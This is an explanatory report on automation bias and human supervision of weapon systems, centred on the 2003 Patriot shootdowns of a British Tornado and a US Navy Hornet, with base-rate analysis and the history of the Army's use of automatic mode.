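# Trust in automated weapons and AI-assisted targeting, from the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to the 2026 Iran war

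## How weapon systems classify targets and how people supervise them

Automated weapons and targeting systems use sensors and software to help find, recognise and attack targets. Air-defence batteries and warships have used such systems for decades, because no crew can calculate by hand where to intercept a missile that will arrive in seconds. Newer programs, many of which use machine learning, search intelligence data for people, buildings and vehicles that a force might attack later. Armed forces normally keep a person in charge of the decision to fire, or at least able to stop the system from firing. People have long disagreed about how much that person's presence helps.

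Much of the evidence comes from two shootdowns in the Iraq war of 2003. US Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on radar), and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of how the Army fitted the system to its operators. Since 2023, reports from Gaza and then from Iran have described software that proposes targets faster than people can examine them. In all these cases, the worry is that tempo, the number of targeting or firing decisions a force makes in a given time, may push forces to rely on a machine's classifications more than its tested reliability warrants.

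### From detection to firing

An engagement (the decision to fire on a target and the act of firing) comes at the end of a sequence. A machine can do some of the work at every step.

| Step | Question | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something there? | Radar, cameras or radio receivers pick up an object, and software follows it as a "track" |
| Classification | What kind of object is it? | Software compares its speed, height, path or image with known types |
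| Identification | Whose is it? | An IFF set (Identification Friend or Foe) sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer |
| Decision | Do the rules of engagement allow a shot, and is it wise? | Software can recommend a shot or, in an automatic mode, order one |
| Firing | Where will the weapon meet the target? | A computer calculates the launch and guides the weapon |

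Kelsey Atherton's *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, published by Brookings, describes how a Patriot battery's radar passes its data to a computerised control station that manages the launch. The interceptor flies towards a meeting point that the computer calculated before firing, takes corrections by radio on the way, and tracks the target with its own radar near the end. A person can add little to these steps. But in the middle of the sequence, at classification, identification and decision, a person might have information the machine lacks, such as that friendly aircraft are returning to base along this route.

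The middle steps, classification and identification, are easy to confuse, but they fail differently. Classification goes wrong when an aircraft's path resembles a missile's. Identification goes wrong when a friendly aircraft does not answer the IFF query. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer can also result from a faulty transponder or a fault in the battery's own equipment, so it is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

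Once software has mislabelled an aircraft as a missile, the crew has less reason and less time to ask whose aircraft it is. The label can also determine whether the crew or the system decides to fire. Under the US Army manual that Brookings quotes, Patriot crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. A mislabelled aircraft can therefore lose the protection that the manual-mode rule was meant to give it.

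### Two kinds of delegation

A defensive weapon such as Patriot classifies a fast-moving object and may fire within seconds. The physics of the attack determines how long the crew can wait, and they may die if they wait too long and the object is a missile. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses whose work Brookings reports, argues that an unmanned platform can show "tactical patience" by moving closer and looking again, since losing a machine is easier to bear than losing a crew or bystanders. The argument is weaker for a battery with soldiers in it.

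Target-generation software produces candidate people, buildings or objects to attack before anyone decides to strike. It may draw on sources such as drone video or phone records. These programs are decision-support systems, which propose, rank or describe options and leave the formal decision to a person. The reviewer is usually not under incoming fire, so any shortage of time comes from the number of proposals and the number of people the force assigns to check them. An officer on an eight-hour shift has twenty minutes per proposal if there are 24, but one minute if there are 480. Commanders have at least some control over the number of proposals per reviewer, whereas a battery crew has no control over the speed of an incoming missile.

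The evidence also differs. An operator can compare the label on a radar track with the track's speed and height. The judgment that a man is a militant is an inference from his contacts, movements and history, and a reviewer who wants to check it may have to rebuild it from records that the software has already condensed.

Official terms don't describe these systems well. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", so it is open to argument whether it covers software that only draws up a list of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would treat the whole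 kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The following month, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

### In the loop, on the loop

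A weapon with a human in the loop fires only if a person authorises it, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it. A distracted operator therefore misses a shot in the first case but fails to stop one in the second. If the system has mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, that failure results in fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

The in-the-loop arrangement is usually safer for people who could be hit by mistake, provided the operator assesses each recommendation before authorising it. An operator who approves whatever the machine recommends still meets the definition but adds no check. Hawley's standard for effective human control is stricter. It requires that soldiers, not the automated system, be the ultimate decision makers, and uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendations does not count.

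In either arrangement, the operator's job is called supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it errs. In a 2017 report that Brookings quotes, Hawley wrote that engineers automate a function because the machine presumably does it better than a person, then rely on a person to notice when the machine does it badly, which people are "very poor" at doing. The operator has to pay steady attention to a display on which almost nothing goes wrong, then, with little warning, make a quick judgement about a situation they have been watching rather than handling.

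In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and Honeywell, used the term automation "abuse" for cases where designers automate functions, and managers put them into service, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever the machine doesn't do. Hawley found that Patriot's designers and testers gave little explicit attention to what those remaining tasks were, or to whether operators could reasonably be expected to perform them.

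### Automation bias, complacency and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley also distinguished two operator errors. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped.

Automation bias is a form of misuse in which a person accepts a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes its two usual forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt, as when a display wrongly shows a missile and the operator fires. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made an error of omission when they did not intervene after the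 automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

The words "other available evidence" matter in assigning blame. An operator shows automation bias if he never looks at a second display that shows the aircraft is friendly. If there is no second display, or the battery lacks the radio link that would have carried the warning, an operator who trusts the machine may be making the best use of the information he has, and the fault lies with whoever deployed the battery without that equipment. Accounts of accidents often fail to distinguish these cases.

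Complacency means checking a system less because one expects it to be right. Loss of vigilance means that attention fades during a long, uneventful watch, which can happen even to an operator who does not particularly trust the machine. Both make errors of omission more likely, and both can leave an operator without an independent picture of the situation to compare with a wrong prompt. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. An inquiry may therefore struggle to determine afterwards which of the two occurred.

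Time pressure may not always make human supervision worse. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect monitoring, along with the automation's reliability, its consistency and how clearly it displays its own state. Kahn and colleagues say that time constraints, workload and stress can either increase or reduce automation bias, but they leave the question outside their study. Experiments are needed to test whether a faster tempo worsens supervision, as critics fear.

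### When trust is misplaced

*Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust, or under-trust, falls short of them. They give the example of paper-mill operators who distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit. The consequences can be worse in air defence, where a crew that dismisses a true missile warning can be killed. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 paper by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the Army Research Laboratory, noted that earlier research had found both over-trust and distrust to be common.

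An operator can also judge a system correctly overall but misjudge one part of it. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. A Patriot crew might have very good reason to trust the radar's measurement of a track's speed but little reason to trust the label the software gives that track.

They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour that also depends on other things, such as workload and lack of time. Someone who doubts a target list but has only one minute to review each entry may approve the entries anyway. To an observer this looks like over-trust, but more time might help, while training the reviewer to be more sceptical would do little.

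### Precision, false alarms and the base rate

To say whether trust exceeds reliability one needs a measure of reliability, and the obvious ones mislead. Three quantities are involved. The hit rate *h* is the share of real targets that the system marks as targets. The false alarm rate *f* is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks. The base rate *b* is the share of real targets among everything the system examines. What the operator needs when a mark appears on the screen is none of these. It is the precision, the share of marked objects that really are targets:

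precision = (*b* × *h*) ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top line counts the true marks and the bottom line counts all marks, true and false.

A hypothetical radar marks 90% of enemy missiles as missiles, but also wrongly marks 1% of friendly aircraft. If it examines 1,000 missiles and 9,000 friendly aircraft, it marks 900 missiles and 90 aircraft. Its precision, the share of marked objects that are missiles, is 900 out of 990, or about 91%, so an operator who fires on every mark will mostly be right. If the same radar examines 10 missiles and 9,990 friendly aircraft, it marks 9 missiles and about 100 aircraft, and its precision drops to roughly 8%. To raise precision to 90% with so few missiles and the same hit rate, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

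The second sky is more realistic for a force that controls the air. A Defense Science Board task force, whose figures Brookings reports, counted 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003 and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Sorties are not radar tracks, so these numbers cannot go straight into the formula, but they show that a real sky can be far from an even mixture.

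The same arithmetic applies to civilian warning systems. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed analytically that a car's alarm can be sensitive, have a low false alarm rate and still be wrong most of the times it sounds, because collisions are rare. A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the system then misses more real events. When false alarms are frequent, operators start to ignore the system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, calls this the cry-wolf effect and cites earlier work in which a person with an alarm did better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate was fairly low. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of the disuse of automation to designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how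 rare the events were.

The base rate can produce over-trust just as easily. A crew that trains on scenarios full of missiles learns to trust the machine because it is nearly always right in them. That trust is accurate in training but far too high in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

### What a tested figure covers

Validated reliability is reliability measured in tests whose conditions resemble those in which the system is used. One such condition is the base rate. Others, which affect the hit rate and false alarm rate, include the types of aircraft, how they fly, the weather, interference from other radars, and whether anyone is trying to deceive the sensor. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, whom Brookings quotes, argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build and verify an autonomous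 system. If he is right, tests are more likely to overstate a system's reliability than to understate it, but nobody can say by how much without measurements from the field.

It also takes many trials to show that errors are rare. If a system makes no false alarms in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the invented radar's rate was no more than one in 10,000, its makers would need some 30,000 trials without a false alarm, using objects that fairly represent those it would encounter in service. Few weapon tests come near that number, and a software change can put the earlier result in doubt.

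Another difficulty with target generation is knowing the right answer. After a radar test, the range staff know which objects were aircraft. But when software labels a person as a militant, the check is often an analyst's opinion, so a precision figure may measure how often the software and the analysts agree, and both can be wrong.

The reliability figure may also describe the machine alone. A pilot overhead depends on the reliability of what Hawley calls the total system, the hardware and its crew. A test can establish that reliability only if ordinary crews operate the console under the workload they would face in war, and if some of the machine's labels are wrong.

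## The Patriot shootdowns of a British Tornado and an American Hornet in 2003

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot batteries fired on eleven supposed missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of those engagements killed allied airmen. If the other nine targets were real missiles, as the Army reported, the engagements had a precision of 9 out of 11, or 82%. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so any aircraft a battery hit had to be friendly.

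The two losses came about ten days apart and had different causes. The Patriot system misclassified the Tornado, whose IFF set had failed. In the Hornet's case, the system probably reported a missile that did not exist, and an officer's precautionary order triggered the launch.

### Tornado ZG710

Much of the public record of the Tornado loss comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

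ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. It was 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, shortly before midnight GMT on the 22nd, which is why sources give both dates. Ground staff had checked the IFF set before engine start and found it working. On the way back, the two airmen did their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right position. The pilot then began descending towards the base.

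A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its path came to match the profile of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's computer, and the crew's display showed such a missile heading straight for them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. They fired, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both airmen before either had begun to eject.

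Patriot's software already counted the lack of an IFF reply among the signs of a hostile missile, so the crew could not treat it as independent confirmation of the missile symbol. The Board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

The Tornado did not reply because its IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. An air-defence unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had reported nothing wrong, but the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission.

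All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. The battery's equipment for Mode 4 worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. In an MIT thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) points out that the battery therefore relied on one source of identification, which failed. But loading the Mode 1 codes might not have saved the aircraft. If the power failure shut down the whole IFF set, the Tornado could not have answered in either mode. The Board said only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

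Another of the Board's factors was "autonomous Patriot battery operation", which meant that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine was acting by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew were at their console throughout, but they lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the Board thought would probably have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

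The Board named eight contributory factors in all:

| Factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and was very broad. The Board thought it should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | The rules were not robust enough to stop a crew firing in self-defence on a friendly aircraft with the wrong label |
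| Firing doctrine and training | The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | Without its own link to headquarters, the crew had a poor picture of the airspace |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded |
| The Tornado's IFF | The set had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
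| Routing and airspace control | The crew flew the published return procedure, whose authors had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries and the reach of their missiles |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for aircrew flying without IFF was misleading |

Five of these eight concern Patriot and the way the US Army used it. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The head of RAF Strike Command added remedies to the Board's own. He wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning that would work whichever part of the IFF set failed.

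Most relevant to trust, the Board judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew's training gave them little reason to treat the classification as provisional. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. However, aircraft launch most anti-radiation missiles, and Iraq's air force never took off. The crew could not have known in the first days of the war that it would stay grounded, but the people who set the classification criteria had more time to consider what Iraq could fire.

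It is less clear how much of the decision the crew made. The Ministry of Defence describes them as launching the missile but does not give the engagement mode. Under the Army manual that Brookings quotes, crews typically engaged anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode, and Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on that mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a minute to stop the launch, and the battery would have fired on the Tornado if they did nothing.

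US Central Command, which ran the war, published its own conclusion in May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American board decided the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures and rules. The board found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The RAF Board agreed that the transponder had failed, but also cited the breadth of Patriot's criteria and the crew's training as factors.

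The RAF Board also rejected early suggestions that the dead crewmen had forgotten to turn on their IFF. It concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, either by accident or on purpose.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation (radar-seeking) missile, which disabled the battery but injured no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. A Patriot crew had just killed two men because it feared a missile of this type.

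Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot probably knew an air-defence radar was tracking him but may have taken it for an Iraqi one. The Register (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with the Patriot unit, as saying that the soldiers thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. Benjamin Lambeth wrote in his history of the air war, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, that many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile.

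### Launchers on standby and the loss of the Hornet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at any target before Patriot fired on it. According to Hawley, crews left the batteries in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby. The computer could still detect and classify tracks, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Taking the launchers out of action was a crude workaround for a gap in the software, and it gave the operator another chance to influence an engagement. Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, but Hawley says that a ballistic missile arrives too fast, and the engagement is too complex, for a person to take part at that level. Automatic mode left the operator on the loop, with few chances to influence an engagement.

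The measure was in force on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18 Hornets back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Central Command's investigation took far longer to appear than its Tornado inquiry. It released a summary in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives its account of what happened near Karbala:

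1. A Patriot battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre.
2. The command centre designated the aircraft's path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile. Its crew decided that they and the unit they were defending were its target.
4. The agreement between the three made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

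Hawley describes the last step differently. He says the tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" so that the batteries would be prepared if they had to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already classified a track as a threat. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired. Hawley says the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment.

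*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) had given much the same account ten months before Central Command's summary came out. Riggs's sources said that an officer ordered the forward unit, Echo Battery, to bring its launchers up to operate, which began a sequence that ended in an automated launch. Riggs had left the battery before that night and relied on people he did not name. His report says in one place that the Tornado was labelled a ballistic missile and in another that it was labelled a cruise missile, and the RAF Board contradicts both. But Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army, supports him on the launcher order. Most likely, the Post's summary describes the order by its effect, while Hawley describes what the officer meant by it.

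Riggs also reports that the soldiers' display gave the missile a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position, and indicated that several batteries were tracking it. Intelligence officers had warned of chemical attacks in that area. The crew had seen many false missile tracks by then, but this one did not look like any of them. When the symbol vanished from the screen, they believed they had destroyed the missile and saved themselves.

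### Why the second look failed

The standby measure was supposed to put a human in the loop, and in a narrow sense it did, since no launcher would have fired if the tactical director had kept silent. But making the launchers ready now also gave them permission to fire, and he thought the two steps were still separate. He gave what he took to be a preparatory order and could then only decide whether to abort the interceptors in flight. Human-factors researchers call this a mode error, in which an action that would be correct in one state of the machine has a different result in another. It was not automation bias, because even if he had doubted the missile label, he would still not have known that "ready" would let the launchers fire.

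The arrangement also split knowledge between the batteries, which set the mode, and the battalion, which gave the order. Commanders had added the measure during a war, after a fatal accident, and it could work only if everyone involved remembered that a routine phrase now had an extraordinary consequence.

Even an officer who understood the mode would have had trouble using the pause well, because the evidence on his screen seemed to get stronger with every report. Suppose each of three observers mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in 100 times. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million times, but if one cause deceives them all, that rises to once in 100 and the second and third reports add nothing. The batteries used the same type of radar and the same software to look at the same piece of sky, and a command centre that builds its picture from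 their data adds no independent observation. Central Command's summary describes the operators' growing confidence but, according to the Post, does not explain how they mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

The console offered a more independent way to check the track. Riggs reports that an operator could press a tab to see more data, including whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before Echo's crew could look at that data.

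Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had time to check when it saw the second Hornet's symbol change from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that the battery received orders to launch, but its officers held off while they examined the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The comparison suggests that a few more seconds and a look at the speed could have saved White. But this is only one case, from unnamed sources, and Alpha's position was also easier because it was well to the rear, while Echo's crew thought that a missile was about to land on them.

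### False tracks and Postol's explanation

Central Command's summary treats the Hornet's loss as a misclassification, in which the crews mistook an aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that the missile track was false, with neither a missile nor an aircraft at that position, and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. When it reached the area and its own radar began to search, it found White's Hornet. On this account the crew never aimed at the aircraft, and Hawley doubts they ever knew for certain that they had engaged it.

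Tighter classification criteria might have saved the Tornado, whose real flight path fell inside a profile that was too broad, but they would do less against a false track that behaves just like a ballistic missile. A working IFF set would not necessarily protect a pilot in White's position either. His transponder could identify his own track as friendly, and Riggs says the batteries' radars clearly showed friendly aircraft in the region, but the transponder's reply would not remove a separate missile track nearby.

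Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, offers a physical explanation of how such tracks could arise. Theodore Postol is an MIT professor who had shown that Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War was much worse than the Army claimed. His explanation starts from the way a radar measures distance. It sends out a pulse, times the echo, and halves the result to allow for the journey out and back:

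distance = (speed of light × time) ÷ 2

If a second radar of the same type is working nearby in the same mode, its pulses also bounce off the aircraft, and some of those echoes reach the first radar. If the first radar processes one of these echoes as its own, it will place a second object at the wrong distance. In Postol's example, the echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds late, which puts this "ghost" 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

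Because the radar points upwards, a ghost that is farther away also appears higher. The ghost of an aircraft 20 kilometres from the radar and 9 kilometres up would appear 35 kilometres away along the same line of sight and almost 16 kilometres up, well above where fighters usually fly. Postol argues that at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a ballistic missile. His slides compare one such ghost with the path of the Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi missile. According to MIT Technology Review, his theory also holds that the system then associates the false target with a real aircraft nearby.

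Several observations fit this explanation. Riggs's unit had gathered with other Patriot batteries in Kuwait, and its soldiers said they had never seen ghost missiles before operating there. A trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice. Hawley's later statement that interference caused the Hornet track is broadly consistent with the explanation, although he does not say the interference came from other Patriots.

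Postol's explanation remains a theory. He worked with estimated battery positions and example trajectories, not with recordings of the radars' signals. Recordings may not exist for the Hornet, since Riggs's sources say that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The simple version of the mechanism also does not explain why two batteries and a command centre agreed on a single missile, since two radars in different places would normally show false tracks at different points in the sky. They may have been sharing one false track and counting it as several, but the published accounts do not establish whether this happened.

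Postol's explanation fits the Tornado less well. His ghosts look like ballistic missiles, but Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, which the RAF Board could explain by the aircraft's recorded descent and silent IFF set. In September 2004 Dawn quoted Postol as saying that "every one" of the claims in the Pentagon's investigation of the Tornado was false. That is hard to accept in full, because the British inquiry examined the wreckage and data recorder itself and confirmed some of the same findings, including the failed IFF.

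### How much of this was over-trust

Patriot's soldiers did not believe everything on their screens. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes Riggs as saying that ghost tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. Even if there were only 200, and the nine Iraqi missiles were the only real ones, just 9 of 209 missile tracks were genuine, or about 4%. That is far below the 82% precision of the engagements. The difference must come from people who held their fire, launchers that were not ready, or tracks that threatened nothing the batteries were defending. Nobody has published figures that would separate these explanations.

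Before the invasion, Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait where soldiers were watching what looked like an incoming missile. A Raytheon employee burst in shouting at them not to shoot, and the soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had already had trouble with similar false tracks, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Those crews therefore had to discover for themselves how often the system was wrong. Patriot had already targeted friendly forces in exercises in 2000 and 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

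Poor communications made the system's mistakes harder to catch. The Tornado's battery communicated through a relay. In Riggs's account, soldiers tried to check suspicious tracks by calling other batteries on cell phones, which often failed. This left a crew with little information besides the system's label for a track. The Hornet's crew had a working link to the command centre but received a false confirmation over it. More communication helps only if it provides evidence unaffected by the same fault.

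The evidence of over-trust is stronger for the Tornado than for the Hornet. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been taught to believe the system and shoot early, and a short delay would probably have corrected the error. Even there, most of the misplaced trust lay with the organisation that wrote the criteria, doctrine and training. In the Hornet's case, the commanders distrusted the system enough to put its launchers on standby. Their mistake was to trust a safeguard that one of their officers misunderstood.

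Time pressure played a part in both shootdowns. Each crew had only one apparent missile to deal with, but a minute or less to act. The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, Echo's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer believed the display and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but the commanders would have had no better way of knowing if one of them had been a real missile.

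### The dispute over blame

No one was punished for the Tornado shootdown. In the Hornet case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director. The board objected less to the "ready" order than to his failure to terminate the engagement after the launch. It held that there was enough evidence for him to have done so while the interceptors were still in flight.

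Hawley thought the reprimand unjustified and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, judging a decision by what became known later. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and that everyone around them overestimated the system's reliability. The board was partly right, because the track's speed was available at the console. But an officer who believes a missile is seconds away from his soldiers needs a strong reason to call off the interceptors, and this one had just received what looked like confirmation from two batteries. How long he had to reconsider is crucial to the dispute, but neither Hawley nor the Post gives a figure.

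Central Command's spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. She also said that General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, and that she did not know its outcome. Someone may have overruled the Army board during that review. Or she may not have counted a reprimand, an administrative measure, as discipline. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. He complained to Riggs that the Army had not told Navy and Air Force pilots that friendly aircraft were appearing on Patriot's screens as missiles.

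After the Hornet shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire without waiting for the inquiries. They could no longer fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the specific shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so Hawley judged that the order took Patriot out of the war. The batteries did not launch again during the invasion, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

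## How the US Army came to trust Patriot's classifications, and what it changed

When the US Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. By 2003 crews were routinely using that mode against missiles, and the Army had taught them to trust it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the change to software the Army had taken from a system built for nuclear war.

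### A mode adapted from Safeguard

Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, and its automatic mode puts him on the loop. These are adjacent levels on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.

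Hawley nonetheless regards the move from semi-automatic to automatic mode as a big step. Semi-automatic mode was a modest advance on Hawk, the Army's previous missile system, but automatic mode gave the computer control of nearly the whole engagement all at once.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that his colleagues had adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's operators gave approval, the computer would have fought the battle, at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Few friendly aircraft would have been in danger there, and a missed warhead would have been a catastrophe. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

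The Army kept the mode because it was available and a mostly automatic air defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Some officers wanted it to be the normal way of operating, but development studies that Hawley took part in suggested it should not be, at least for attacks by aircraft. The studies found the computer's engagement rules too "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The 1984 guidance reflected that finding.

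### The Scuds of 1991 and the years after

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Crews first used that ability against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and they switched to automatic mode because semi-automatic mode was too slow.

The Army came out of the war very pleased with Patriot. Postol disputed how many Scuds it had stopped, but even a perfect record against them would have revealed little about the danger to friendly pilots, which depends on the false alarm rate rather than the hit rate. The war produced only anecdotal evidence about false alarms. Hawley mentions several reports of close calls in which automatic mode had misclassified or misidentified friendly aircraft. Nobody died in these incidents, so the reports did little to reduce the Army's confidence.

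After the war the Army put less experienced people in Patriot crews, gave them less training, and narrowed what they practised. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, an Army lessons-learned briefing after the 2003 invasion said that Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had weakened.

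Meanwhile, Patriot's automated engagement logic misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and that operator training, tactics and standing procedures never included information about it. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the known classification errors, but no test checked whether they could, and the Army was teaching crews that the system could be trusted without question.

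### The warning of 1992

In 1992, while working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre in Texas, Hawley read the existing research on automation and decided that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but did not persuade them. He then made his case in a paper that he did not publish at the time. After the 2003 shootdowns, he says, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

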